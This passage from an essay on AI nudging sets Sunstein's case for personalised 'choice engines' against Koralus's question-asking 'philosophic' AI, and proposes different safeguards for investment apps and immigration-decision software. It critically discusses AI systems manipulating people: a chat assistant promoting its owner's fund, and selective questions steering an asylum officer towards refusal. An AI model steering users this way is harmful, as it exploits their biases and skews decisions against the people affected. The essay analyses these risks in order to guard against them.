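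Sunstein argues that nudges are inevitable and that general objections to them are therefore pointless. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, replies that many rewordings of a choice make no difference on average, and that an employer can avoid setting a default by making people choose. Some arrangements also arise without a designer, and Koralus compares calling these "choice architecture" to calling uncharted rainforest a garden. He is right that unavoidable influence does not excuse deliberate steering. Every screen has some effect, but an agency can measure the effects of different screens before choosing one, and it should have to defend its choice.

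### Choice engines and systems that ask questions

If some influence is unavoidable, software might influence people in their own interest. In *Choice engines and paternalistic AI*, Sunstein (2024) argues for "choice engines", AI systems that help consumers choose when they lack information or have biases that lead them to harm their future selves. A choice engine for investors might detect that a customer ignores fees and show her what each fund would leave her with after thirty years. Sunstein wants such systems to be highly personalised, because people care about different things, and to leave people free to choose. In *Liberal AI* (Sunstein, 2026), he argues that choice engines can preserve autonomy and respect dignity while helping people overcome their biases, and considers laws that would authorise or require them.

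Sunstein acknowledges that self-interested companies could use choice engines to exploit the same biases, and that the AI may have biases of its own. The chat assistant that promotes its owner's fund is an example of a choice engine misused by such a company. His case for choice engines is therefore much stronger when customers pay for the service themselves than when it earns commissions.

Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* describes a problem that would remain even if the operator were honest. Every option stays available, but the system is so convenient and so often right that people stop wanting to override it. Good software can therefore increase automation bias, as the review that Kahn and colleagues cite also suggests.

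Koralus adds that it is hard to hold anyone accountable for personalised nudges. People can publicly debate a warning label that everyone sees, but they can't easily do that with a prompt that only one person saw. He thinks a general notice that an AI "may contain nudges in the public interest" would be about as useful as a cookie banner. An auditor could partly solve this problem if the operator had to record what the system showed each user and why.

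Koralus proposes AI that behaves like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure the student has faced the main questions and can still defend the answer, rather than trying to win the student over to a conclusion. Koralus says a judgment that survives such questions is in "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek for questioning. In his example, someone in a hurry who would normally order fish and vegetables sees a banner about the most popular dishes and picks one for fear of missing out. On reflection, that person would not care what was popular. A "Top Movers" list could sway an investor in the same way, whereas a question such as "When will you need this money?" would bring up something that matters to her.

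Koralus accepts that questions can manipulate too. Suppose a system asks an asylum officer, "Have you considered that the claimant had a job offer in Leeds?" but never asks about the warning from his friend in the police. Each question is fair, but together they steer the officer towards refusal as effectively as a slanted summary. Koralus answers that the system must itself seek the truth, not just talk like a philosopher. An auditor would have to test this by giving the system matched cases and checking whether it questions grants as hard as refusals. Koralus also recognises that too many questions cause paralysis. An officer with twenty files waiting may also answer them without thinking.

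### Different rules for officers and investors

Investors can agree to be steered because the money is theirs, but officers cannot give this consent on behalf of applicants. An investor might ask an app to delay her risky trades by a day, hide daily prices or enrol her in a savings plan, and it would be reasonable to let her cancel these later.

Personalisation also needs different limits for investors and officers. An investment adviser has good reason to fit its advice to a customer's goals and to warn her about mistakes she tends to make. An agency may train an officer who keeps overlooking medical evidence, but it has no good reason to time a suggested refusal for the hour when that officer is most tired. Applicants with the same facts should have the same chance of success whichever officer handles the file, so the agency should give officers the same advice in the same order unless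 it is running a controlled test.

For investors, the most useful rule is to remove the conflict of interest where possible, since the experiments on disclosure give little reason to rely on a label. Any remaining conflict should appear beside the recommendation it affects, along with a fair account of the cheaper alternative. Customers can then go to another firm, but an applicant can't choose a different immigration agency, so the agency owes applicants protections that a firm need not offer its customers. It should tell them that software contributed to the decision, let them correct an interview summary before an officer relies on it, and let them ask for a person to reconsider the case without seeing the original recommendation. It may have to withhold some details until after an enforcement action, but it should disclose them then.
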